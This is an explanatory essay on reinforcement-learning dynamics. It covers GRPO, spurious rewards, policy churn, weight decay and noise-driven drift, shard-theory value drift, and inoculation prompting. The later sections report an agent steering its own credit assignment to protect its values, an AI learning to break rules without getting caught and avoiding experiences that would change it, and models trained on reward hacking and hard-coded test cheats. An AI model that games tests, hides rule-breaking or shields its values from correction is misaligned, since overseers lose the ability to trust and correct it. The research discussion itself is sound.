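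Most of the benefit seems to come from the entropy weighting. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.90 per cent with the full method and 46.79 per cent with ordinary GRPO. When Le and colleagues gave every answer in a uniform group a plain +1 or −1, the average was 46.88 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO, which gives them zeros. The full method worked best with α at 0.1, but at 0.05 it did no better than GRPO and at 0.3 it did worse.

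Other developers try to restore mixed groups. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces an answer in an all-wrong group with a past correct one. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of the model's sampling according to each prompt's history. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that the rate of uniform groups fell by 17 per cent when the developers of a far larger model sampled more answers per prompt, but about 5 per cent of groups were still uniform after all such measures. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that have recently produced mixed groups. Accuracy rose faster than with the ordinary method but eventually reached the same level, so uniform groups slowed training in that experiment but made little difference to the final accuracy.

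### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

Even when every advantage is zero, other terms in the training objective can change the model. With both of the common ones, the objective is

J = reward term − βD(π‖π_ref) + cH(π)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. H is the policy's entropy, and β and c set the strength of the two terms. Standard GRPO includes the KL penalty, but the entropy bonus is optional.

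The KL penalty and the entropy bonus can change the policy without any reward prediction error. The KL penalty moves the policy back towards the reference, and the entropy bonus moves it towards giving every option the same probability. Suppose a model always answers a problem with either "1/2" or "0.5", and both earn full marks. The reference model writes "1/2" 90 per cent of the time, but earlier training has reduced this to 70 per cent. The KL penalty alone would raise the probability of "1/2" towards 90 per cent, and an entropy bonus alone would lower it towards 50 per cent. With both at equal strength, it settles at 75 per cent.

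The KL penalty can also bring back mistakes. If the model has mastered a problem that the reference model often got wrong, the reward term doesn't oppose the penalty during a run of uniform groups, and further training pulls the model back towards its old errors. Once it makes some, groups again contain both right and wrong answers, and the reward term resists further drift.

DAPO leaves out the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length is expected to move far from its starting point. A uniform group in that system really does contribute nothing. (Updates from other prompts and weight decay can still change the model's answers, as the next section explains.)

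The reward term tends to counteract an entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy during training mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Ordinary GRPO assigns no positive advantages when every answer in a group earns the same reward, whereas RL-ZVP assigns them whenever every answer is correct. Entropy fell as Le and colleagues trained their models with RL-ZVP.

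### Training on random rewards

If a coin flip decides the reward for each of eight answers, all eight will get the same reward in only about one group in 128. In the other groups, the answers receive positive and negative advantages unrelated to their quality. These errors still change the weights, so training on random rewards differs from training with no error.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding each answer with a probability of one half raised it by 21.4, and rewarding any answer the model placed in a box, whether right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

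On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Qwen's general-purpose models improved with most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect ones and sometimes got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to "code reasoning", in which a model writes Python code as part of its working but cannot run it. They measured how often each model did this before training and how accurate it was with and without code. They also tested the effect of making the model begin its answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python.

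| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when made to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

Only the first model in the table benefited from code. Random rewards raised the share of its answers containing code from 65 to 95.6 per cent, and its accuracy rose too. Code was only part of the explanation, because the model's MATH-500 score improved just as much when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

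### How clipping could favour common behaviour

Random rewards should have no average effect, since each answer is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. GRPO, like PPO, often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these updates can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token whose probability began at 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. *DAPO* uses the same example to show that the upper limit does not restrain tokens that are already likely, because no probability can exceed 1.

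Once a token's probability falls below the lower limit, negative advantages stop having an effect but positive ones still push it up. Above the upper limit, the reverse happens. A token that began at 0.9 can fall below its lower limit of 0.72 but can't rise above its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only push it upwards. A token that began at 0.01 can cross either of its limits, 0.008 or 0.012. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included writing code.

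To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. Runs without clipping improved with some random seeds and got worse with others, much as the two-word program without a baseline drifted when both words earned the same reward.

They also varied the probability that the random reward was 1. At probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. With groups of eight and a probability of 0.001, all the answers would earn the same reward in more than 99 per cent of groups, but when a single answer was rewarded, dividing by the standard deviation would give it an advantage of +2.65. At a probability of 0, every answer earned the same reward and the model did not change. A KL penalty would have made no difference in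 that run because the model never moved away from its reference.

Training changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's policy, but the experiments give no reason to think that the model came to pursue a different goal. To solve problems, it relied more on writing Python and less on its other existing methods. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

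### Later challenges

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have been trained on the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly completed 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on calculation problems that it could not have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewards that favoured wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

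Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They agree that clipping under random rewards lowers the entropy of a model's output, making it more predictable, but found that this alone does not improve performance. According to *Checking the Checkers*, their case is that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and that random rewards have also helped models outside the Qwen family. Qwen's exposure to the test problems would not easily explain those gains.

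The effect of training depends on the starting model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another test, the prompts were random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the results differed sharply between the two conditions. The paper suggests that random rewards can help when the prompt already leads the model to produce some useful behaviour and a series of updates happens to reinforce it.

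*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A direct comparison would involve training several model families with and without clipping, using many random seeds, and testing them on newly written problems. If the gains disappeared on the new problems, memorised answers would be the likelier cause. If the gains remained but depended on clipping, Shao and colleagues' explanation would have more support.

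## Neural networks whose values change in situations they were not trained on

When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, that prompt adds nothing to a language model's training. The model's answers to it can still change because the other prompts in the batch adjust weights that the network uses for all of them. A network with two weights shows this. Its value for situation A is V(A) = w₁, and its value for situation B is V(B) = w₁ + w₂. At the start w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, so both values are 1. A always gives a reward of 1, as predicted, but B gives 3. The episode ends after either reward, so the TD error is the reward minus the value.

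On the first visit to B, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.2. This raises V(B) to 1.4 and V(A) to 1.2, although the learner did not visit A and A's reward was never uncertain.

| Stage | w₁, which is also V(A) | w₂ | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one visit to B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| After many visits to B alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After one further visit to A | 1.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
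| After many visits to both | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the learner visits A right after its first visit to B, the error at A is −0.2 and V(A) falls to 1.18. If it visits only B, V(A) keeps rising until the error at B reaches zero. V(A) is then 2, twice the reward at A, and stays at 2 until the learner visits A.

The correction is slow because it also spreads. Lowering V(A) lowers V(B), which creates a new error at B, and the next visit to B pushes V(A) part of the way back up. A learner that alternates between A and B needs about 50 visits to each to bring V(A) within 0.1 of the right value. If it visited only A, it would need 22 visits, but V(B) would become wrong again.

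Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a general formula for small updates. In the notation of the example, it is

change in V(A) ≈ α × k(A,B) × δ(B)

Here δ(B) is the error at B, and the kernel k(A,B) measures how much the two values depend on the same weights. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the product of the two values' sensitivities to each weight. V(A) has sensitivities of 1 and 0, and V(B) has 1 and 1, so the kernel is 1 and V(A) changes by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. If each situation had its own entry in a table, the kernel between A and B would be zero and V(A) would not have changed. So a prediction error about B changed the value of A.

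*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) warns that such changes can grow with each update when a learner uses its own estimates as targets. Suppose a learner values situation C at w and situation D at 2w, C leads to D, and neither gives any reward. The learner trains only on C, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. When w is 0, its predictions are correct, so there is no error and w does not change. But if a small disturbance moves w away from 0, the error becomes 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, and each update makes w 8 per cent larger. After 50 updates w is 47 times the size of the original disturbance, and it keeps growing without limit.

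### Policy churn

In a large network, nearly all situations share weights. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes an agent's preferred action, the one with the highest stored value. Many game-playing agents keep an older copy of their network, called a target network, to make their training targets more stable. Schaul and colleagues waited until this copy was exactly one update older than the current network. They then counted how often the preferred action differed between the two networks in situations drawn from the agent's stored experience.

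In tests on 15 Atari games, Schaul and colleagues found that one update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of situations for one agent, DoubleDQN, and in about 6 per cent for another, R2D2, which has a different network, optimiser and batch size. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 experiences. At a rate of 10 per cent, the preferred action in the average situation would change about a million times over a full training run of ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of the method, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of situations, and the median guess was 1,000.

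The churn continues after the agent has stopped improving. In *Pong*, where the agent's late play was arguably perfect, each update still changed about 5 per cent of preferred actions. Most of these changes can't have been improvements, but they needn't have been harmful either, since a player can often go up and then left, or left and then up, with the same result. An agent that switches between equally good routes is still pursuing the same thing, so this kind of churn isn't value drift.

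A change of preferred action is also a poor measure of how far the stored values moved. If an agent values two actions at 5.00 and 4.98, raising the second value by 0.03 changes which action it prefers. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Giving the agents extra redundant actions made little difference, so actions with identical effects were not the main cause of churn.

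Churn helped with exploration. DoubleDQN normally makes 1 per cent of its moves at random so that it will try new things. When the random moves were switched off after the first 2 per cent of training, it still learned well in many games, because its preferred moves changed so often that it tried new things anyway. Schaul and colleagues then removed most of the churn from its behaviour by letting the target network choose the moves. This network changed only once every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. Performance sometimes fell even with the random moves left in, and without them it collapsed in most games. Refreshing the target network more often than about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, so exploration needs some churn, but far less than these agents produce.

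### What causes churn, and how to reduce it

Churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents and continued training them on data from a fixed policy, so it does not depend on the agent's changing behaviour altering the data it learns from. It also persisted when they replaced the TD targets, which move as the network learns, with the returns the agent had actually received. It dropped sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, which left a linear learner. They propose that churn needs both a deep network, in which one update can affect every situation, and noisy updates. Image classification may produce less churn. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, the network changed its label for the average image about ten times in the whole of training.

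Tang and Berseth also found churn in other kinds of agent, including ones trained with PPO. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it applies only to situations in the current batch. Suppose the limit is a ratio of 1.2, and an action's probability has already risen by a factor of 1.15. If an update on other situations raises it by another 10 per cent, the ratio exceeds the limit at 1.265 without triggering clipping.

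They also argue that churn compounds. A shift in values changes the targets and preferred actions that the next update relies on, which biases that update and produces more churn. Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises the network at each step for changing its outputs on a second batch of situations. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised PPO's average final score from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a simulated humanoid. The gains were less consistent when agents learned from a fixed dataset. In one of six maze tasks, the version that limited changes to the policy scored slightly lower than the original algorithm, though within the margin of error.

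Reducing churn helped Tang and Berseth's agents, but removing it hurt some of Schaul's. These results are compatible if ordinary agents have much more churn than they need for exploration, as the experiment with the refreshed network suggests.

Churn can also increase as an agent trains on more tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that face one task after another and gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. As this happened, churn increased and the rank of the kernel matrix fell, so the network had fewer independent ways to change its outputs. A version of CHAIN improved learning on several sets of tasks.

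Another approach is to keep some updates from changing the outputs that matter at the moment. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) tested this on a classifier that learns from a stream of data and replays old examples to avoid forgetting them. A replay update changed 4.39 per cent of the classifier's predictions on the current batch, but only 0.33 per cent when a mask was used to isolate those predictions from replay. Nobody knows whether a similar mask would work as well for an agent whose targets depend on its own estimates.

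### Two readings of the TD error

A developer might test whether learning has stopped by checking that the average TD error is zero, but the result depends on which error she computes. Rojas and Lee call the target minus the prediction the explicit error, and the change in the prediction divided by the learning rate the implicit error. On the first visit to B in the two-weight network, the explicit error was 2. The prediction rose by 0.4, so the implicit error was 4.

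With batches, one average can be zero while the other is not. The table applies Rojas and Lee's definitions to batches of one visit to A and one to B, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Explicit errors at A and B | Average explicit error | Change in V(A) | Change in V(B) | Average implicit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and +2 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.5 |
| +3 and −2 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
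| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the developer would conclude from the explicit error that learning had stopped, although V(B) is still rising. In the second row she would draw the same wrong conclusion from the implicit error, because the two changes cancel. She can rule out a change only in the last row, where every individual error is zero. Neither average covers situations outside the batch, such as A on the learner's first visit to B.

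The difference matters in practice for algorithms that use the average error to calculate something else. Some agents, for example, use it to keep a running estimate of their average reward per step. Rojas and Lee found that in *Breakout* this estimate could grow out of control when the agent updated it with the explicit error, and that it was much steadier with the implicit error. It is still not known how large the gap between the two errors can become in a deep network.

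Rojas and Lee list the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, as another possible source of the gap. Many optimisers use momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, so the weights keep changing briefly if the errors suddenly drop to zero. If 90 per cent carries over, the following steps are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the size of the last step before the drop, and so on. Together they move the weights nine times as far as that last step did, unless new errors oppose them.

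### Weight decay

Weight decay lasts as long as training does. Developers often use it to keep a network's weights small, by subtracting a small fraction of every weight at each update whatever the errors are. For a single situation with value w and reward r, the update becomes

w ← w + α(r − w) − αλw

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Suppose r is 1, w is 1, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.01. The reward is fully predicted, yet the value falls to 0.999. That creates a small error, which pushes the value back up. The two forces balance at w = r/(1 + λ), or about 0.990, where the error is a constant 0.0099. Under this rule, the value changes when the error is zero and stands still when it is not.

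The balance lasts only while the reward keeps arriving. When the learner stops visiting a situation, nothing offsets the decay, and the situation's value halves about every 690 updates.

Shared weights make the result harder to predict. The earlier learner that has visited only B has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Many other pairs of weights would predict B's reward of 3 equally well, and decay moves the learner towards the pair with the smallest weights, 1.5 and 1.5. If it continues to visit B, V(B) stays at about 2.99, while V(A) falls from 2 to 1.74 after about 690 updates and eventually to 1.49. A developer who monitored only B would see almost no change. V(A) happens to move closer to A's actual reward of 1, but if that reward had been 2, the same decay would have made a correct value wrong.

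Policies can decay in the same way. If the two-word program that outputs "wedding" 90 per cent of the time now earns the same reward for both words, then with an exact baseline the rewards don't change the policy. Weight decay applied directly to the logits still shrinks the difference between them. When that difference has halved, the probability of "wedding" is 75 per cent, and it continues to fall towards 50. The KL penalty discussed in the previous section would instead pull the policy towards a reference model. In a language model, decay acts on billions of weights rather than on the logits, so its effect on any particular answer is hard to predict. All of these figures were calculated for very small learners. They show that decay can change a fully predicted value, but not how much it does so in systems that people use.

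### Drift caused by noise

Random rewards can also move a network among solutions that fit equally well. The mathematics comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers, or labels. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) analyses training in which each label receives fresh random noise at every step. A network that predicts the true label then has an average error of zero, but its individual errors are not zero. The same was true of the coin-flip learner in the first section, whose value fluctuated but did not drift. In a network with more than one layer, such fluctuations can produce a steady drift.

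Take a network that multiplies two weights, V = uv, and a reward that is 1.5 or 0.5 at random, so that the correct value is 1. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 will do. If e is the error on one trial, the update is

u ← u + αev

v ← v + αeu

Squaring both lines and subtracting shows that each update multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − α²e². Because the error is squared, positive and negative errors both make the two weights more equal, even though they cancel in the value.

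Suppose another situation, C, has the value V(C) = u. If u starts at 2 and v at 0.5, the trained value starts out correct and V(C) starts at 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, u² − v² halves in about 27,000 updates, by which time V(C) has fallen to about 1.5. V(C) ends up near 1, while the trained value stays close to 1 throughout. If the reward had been exactly 1 on every trial, e would have been zero and neither weight would have moved, so the drift requires errors that average zero but are not all zero.

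Blanc and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among the weights that give zero training error, noise moves the network towards those where the outputs on the training data are least sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the example, these are the weights with the smallest u² + v², which means u = v = 1. They also fitted small networks to 12 points on a graph. Without noise, the curve between the points depended on the random starting weights. With noise, the networks first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, settled on simpler curves. The effect did not occur in networks with only one trainable layer. This agrees with the two-weight network for A and B, where noise in B's reward always moves w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and V(A) fluctuates but doesn't drift.

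The drift is slow because its speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate in the example would make V(C) take four times as long to fall. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the weights as moving quickly back and forth across a valley of good solutions while drifting slowly along its floor. Blanc and colleagues' analysis covered too short a period for the weights to travel far. Li and colleagues follow the weights for about 1/α² steps, long enough for them to move substantially, and allow other kinds of noise. If the noise also pushes the weights along the valley floor, they wander randomly as well as drift. The theorem holds in the limit as the learning rate approaches zero and assumes that the good solutions form a smooth surface, possibly in several separate pieces.

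### How much of this applies to reinforcement learning

Schaul's and Tang's groups measured churn directly in reinforcement-learning agents, so it certainly happens there. But their agents still had prediction errors on the batches they trained on. Even the near-perfect *Pong* player is therefore only evidence that values change outside the batch while some errors remain, and doesn't show that they change when every error is zero.

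Blanc's and Li's groups studied noise-driven drift in networks whose average error had reached zero, but only in supervised learning. Their results should apply most easily to an agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy from the returns it received, because this is ordinary regression in which random rewards act as label noise. TD learning violates their assumptions because its targets change as the network changes. An agent that acts on its estimates also changes which situations it sees, and it may return to one it had neglected and correct the value there.

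A fairly simple experiment could test whether the theory applies here. Researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same fixed set of experiences, without weight decay, until their average error in each situation was close to zero. One copy would receive constant rewards and the other random rewards with the same averages. The researchers would then keep training both copies for at least 1/α² updates and track the values of situations left out of the data. If the theory applies, those values should settle in the first copy and keep moving in the second, even after averaging out the wobble. Repeating the experiment with TD targets would test whether moving targets strengthen the drift or hide it.

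## Rewards that the learner attributes to something else

In a network with shared weights, a reward in one situation can change values in other situations, and the learner has no control over which ones. Alex Turner has argued that an agent with enough insight into its own learning could gain that control. By choosing what to think about when a reward arrived, it could choose which of its values the reward would strengthen.

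### Value drift in shard theory

Turner's argument belongs to shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope to explain how reward shapes people's values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who has often enjoyed cake has a shard that becomes active when they see cake and favours plans that end in eating it. Past rewards shaped this shard, but the theory does not usually treat it as a prediction of reward.

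In this theory's narrower sense, value drift is a substantial change in the relative influence of the shards active in everyday situations. Turner's simplest example is cocaine. Its large reward strengthens the decision to take it so much that the resulting shard becomes active in an unusually wide range of situations. Drift can also be an improvement, as when someone learns to manage their anger.

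Credit assignment determines which thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. Turner points out that it depends on what is in the person's mind, not directly on the outside world. He imagines captors who blindfold someone, convince them that they are about to taste a lollipop, and fake the taste by electrically stimulating their tongue. The victim would not come to like electrical stimulation, because they never knew about it.

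In another of Turner's examples, a villain ties someone to a chair and stimulates their brain's reward circuits to turn them into an addict. Turner proposes that the victim pretend to be saving a puppy's life, convincingly enough to fool their own credit assignment. The stimulation would then strengthen the victim's altruism.

He tries a milder version himself. When his friend John compliments his writing, he might by default come to want John's approval more. So he dwells on the careful thinking that earned the compliment, hoping to strengthen that habit. He admits he has no rigorous argument that attention redirects credit in this way, and he thinks the full version isn't feasible for people.

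### How attribution differs from prediction

A simple learning rule separates Turner's claim from the claim that a predicted reward teaches nothing:

Δwᵢ = α × xᵢ × δ

Here wᵢ is the strength of one motive, α is the learning rate, δ is the reward prediction error and xᵢ is that motive's share of the credit. Turner's claim concerns xᵢ, while the claim about predicted rewards concerns δ.

Suppose John's compliment is a complete surprise worth 1, and α is 0.1. If the desire for approval gets all the credit, it grows by 0.1. If careful thinking gets 80 per cent of the credit, it grows by 0.08 and the desire for approval by only 0.02. If Turner had fully expected the compliment, neither would grow, however he explained it. (His own account has reward itself do the strengthening, but his argument about credit would also work with a prediction error, including the action-conditioned one he proposed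 elsewhere.)

An agent's values don't change when δ is zero, but this requires the agent to predict the amount of reward correctly. They also don't change when xᵢ is zero, though this may require the agent to be wrong about why the reward came, or at least to pretend to be. Prediction would not help the victim in the chair if the villain stimulates dopamine neurons directly, because on the standard account he is supplying the error signal itself, and no expectation can cancel it.

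Experiments support part of Turner's claim. Steinberg's rats learned about the lamp when dopamine stimulation came during trials with the lamp but not when it came between them, so what the animal is experiencing at the time matters. However, the lamp was physically present, unlike an imagined puppy. The closest parallel to the puppy is the unproven suggestion that preconditioned rats associate food with their memory of an absent cue.

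A commenter on Turner's post objected that the agent would have to disconnect its thoughts from reality whenever a dangerous reward arrived. That might work for rare and predictable events, but if everyday life constantly causes drift, the agent would spend so much time pretending that it couldn't do anything useful. The commenter also noted that the method covers only drift caused by reward, while an AI's values might also change when it builds a successor or when its concepts change.

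Another exchange concerned Turner's story about Alice, an atheist with a religious boyfriend, Rick. Because she wants to please him, she finds innocent reasons to go to church, such as respect or curiosity, and she eventually converts. A commenter asked how planning driven by this desire could stay hidden from her atheism if both draw on the same knowledge of the world. Turner replied that some planning may be unconscious, and so invisible to some shards, but he called this an important uncertainty. If he is right, an agent might understand how reward changes its values and still not notice the change as it happens.

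### Reward as evidence about values

Turner's victim survives by self-deception, whereas John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people can discount a misleading reward by understanding it correctly. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they argue that people can be mistaken about their own values, and that the brain treats reward as evidence for or against their beliefs about those values.

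In one example, a person tries escamoles, enjoys them, and so comes to value them. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and values them less. Next, the person learns that escamoles are healthy and values them more again without any reward signal, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that an inborn aversion to insects would have caused the disgust anyway, and partly reverses the loss of value that followed it.

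That last step is explaining away, as with the noise and the light in blocking. Suppose the person starts with a 30 per cent probability that eating larvae really conflicts with their values, and that such a conflict would always cause disgust. If nothing else could cause disgust, feeling it would raise the probability to 100 per cent. If an inborn reflex would cause it 80 per cent of the time anyway, the probability rises only to

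0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.35

In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to drugs. A person who feels a rush after taking a drug should conclude that the drug is interfering with their rewards, not that their values have changed. If the drug always causes a rush, the rush is no evidence about values. The formula then gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, the probability the person started with.

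On this view, a reward can be much larger than expected and still teach a person nothing about their values if they attribute it to something else, such as a drug. A TD learner would instead raise the value of whatever came before the reward. A person's estimate of their values can also change without a new reward. If someone feels a rush during an evening's activity and discovers a week later that their drink had been drugged, their estimate of how much they value that activity should fall. The discovery surprises them about the cause of the rush, but not about its size.

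A presentation by de Font Reaulx compares reward with vision. A signal from the eye updates the brain's estimate of how far away an object is, but the signal is not the distance. Reward likewise updates an estimate of "basic value", while the basic value itself stays fixed, and an artificially produced reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The comparison also suggests that understanding has limited power to correct the estimate, because people usually still see an illusion after they know how it works. Dickinson's reaction to watermelon, which made him gag although the wine was more likely to have made him ill, suggests the same limit. A person's considered opinion of their values may change while the stored value that drives the reaction stays the same.

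### Whether there is anything to infer

One commenter objected that there are only reward signals and people's beliefs about them, with no separate values that the rewards could be evidence about. On this view, when someone reflects on their disgust, they may change only how they describe themselves, or one part of their brain may retrain another. Their new self-image may also feed back into their rewards, in which case they are partly choosing their values rather than discovering them.

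Wentworth and Lorell reply that values are real in the way that Harry Potter is real. No boy wizard exists, but readers can learn about him and predict what he will do, because many books and films describe the same character consistently. Likewise, a person has values to the extent that a consistent set of preferences gives the shortest accurate description of their rewards. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and that the sceptic would be right if rewards had no such description.

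The critic answered that the description still allows more than one interpretation of the same experiences. Someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill could say that the illness disrupted their rewards, or that they value singing only when healthy. The reply was that such uncertainty is normal. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature, and temperature is still a useful idea. But measuring more particles reduces that uncertainty, whereas more rewards would not settle the argument about singing, because both accounts predict the same ones. The reply therefore supports the idea of values but doesn't show that a drug-induced reward must be an error. Another commenter pointed out that some people who take a drug simply conclude that they like it.

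A different objection, from a reader of *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, is that someone who expects to enjoy an activity and finds it disappointing has learned about the activity, not about their values. The reader also argued that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed, as wine does when it matures, rather than discovered what they valued all along.

Whether the Dead Sea rats' values changed depends on how those values are described. One commenter argued that the rats had always valued a balanced body, rather than switching from disvaluing salt to valuing it. The reply was that values have changed only if two sets of preferences describe the rewards better than one does. By that standard the rats' values stayed the same, since the single rule r(salt, body) covers both states.

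### Limiting updates to desires

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose desires TD learning keeps adjusting to fit its rewards. Understanding the cause of a reward would protect this AI less. Unless something limits the updates, an AI that sometimes gains by breaking rules without getting caught will come to want to break rules, even if it knows exactly why it gained. In the update rule above, that limit has to come from the learning rate, α.

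Byrnes proposes that one component of human compassion learns what other people are like only when they are physically present. When they are absent, its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to the thought of their suffering. People would therefore not unlearn compassion each time they benefit from harming someone they cannot see. As an example, Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he agrees to the destruction of a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. The account is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls it simplified.

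A developer could try something similar by giving an AI a strong desire for "human flourishing" and preventing later updates from outweighing it. This could keep the AI from learning to exploit loopholes in its reward function, but too little updating also causes problems. The AI's final desires may depend on accidents such as the order of its experiences, which Byrnes considers the minor problem. The major one is that concepts change as an AI learns. New technology may create situations that fit one meaning of "flourishing" and violate another. A person would check their own reactions again, but an AI without human social instincts might settle the question in a way that people would find appalling.

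A reader disagreed, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already use intuitions learned from human culture to reason about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes thinks such cases are more familiar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction.

Stopping the updates can also preserve a mistake. Byrnes cites Scott Alexander's idea of "trapped priors", which may explain some phobias. A person sees a harmless spider and expects to feel alarm, and that expectation produces the alarm. The prediction matches what the person feels, so even thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it.

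Byrnes has doubts about stopping all updates early, partly because of the order in which an AI would learn. He expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught is more immediately connected with how others react. An agent may also avoid experiences that it expects would change it, as the AI does in Turner's diamond story.

### Inoculation prompting

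The experiments closest to testing whether understanding a reward can limit its effects use inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then remove the instruction when they use the model. They don't ask the model to protect its own values. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

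Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. It involves no reward, so there is no reward prediction error. Learning depends on how low a probability the model assigned to each word of the example, so the error is more like the action prediction error in habit learning.

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model later showed both traits on unrelated prompts. If each training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. If the instruction was about capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

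Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues had discovered this in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan's group added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause the effect. The datasets contained insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The line greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three, though the models still showed the narrow trait when the line was removed.

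Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four other settings. In one, they trained a Qwen model on programming solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coded answers, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, it did better than before training, although every example was a cheat. It still learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid Python.

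The other settings involved a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and toxic Reddit replies. Inoculation helped in all three, but not with every wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

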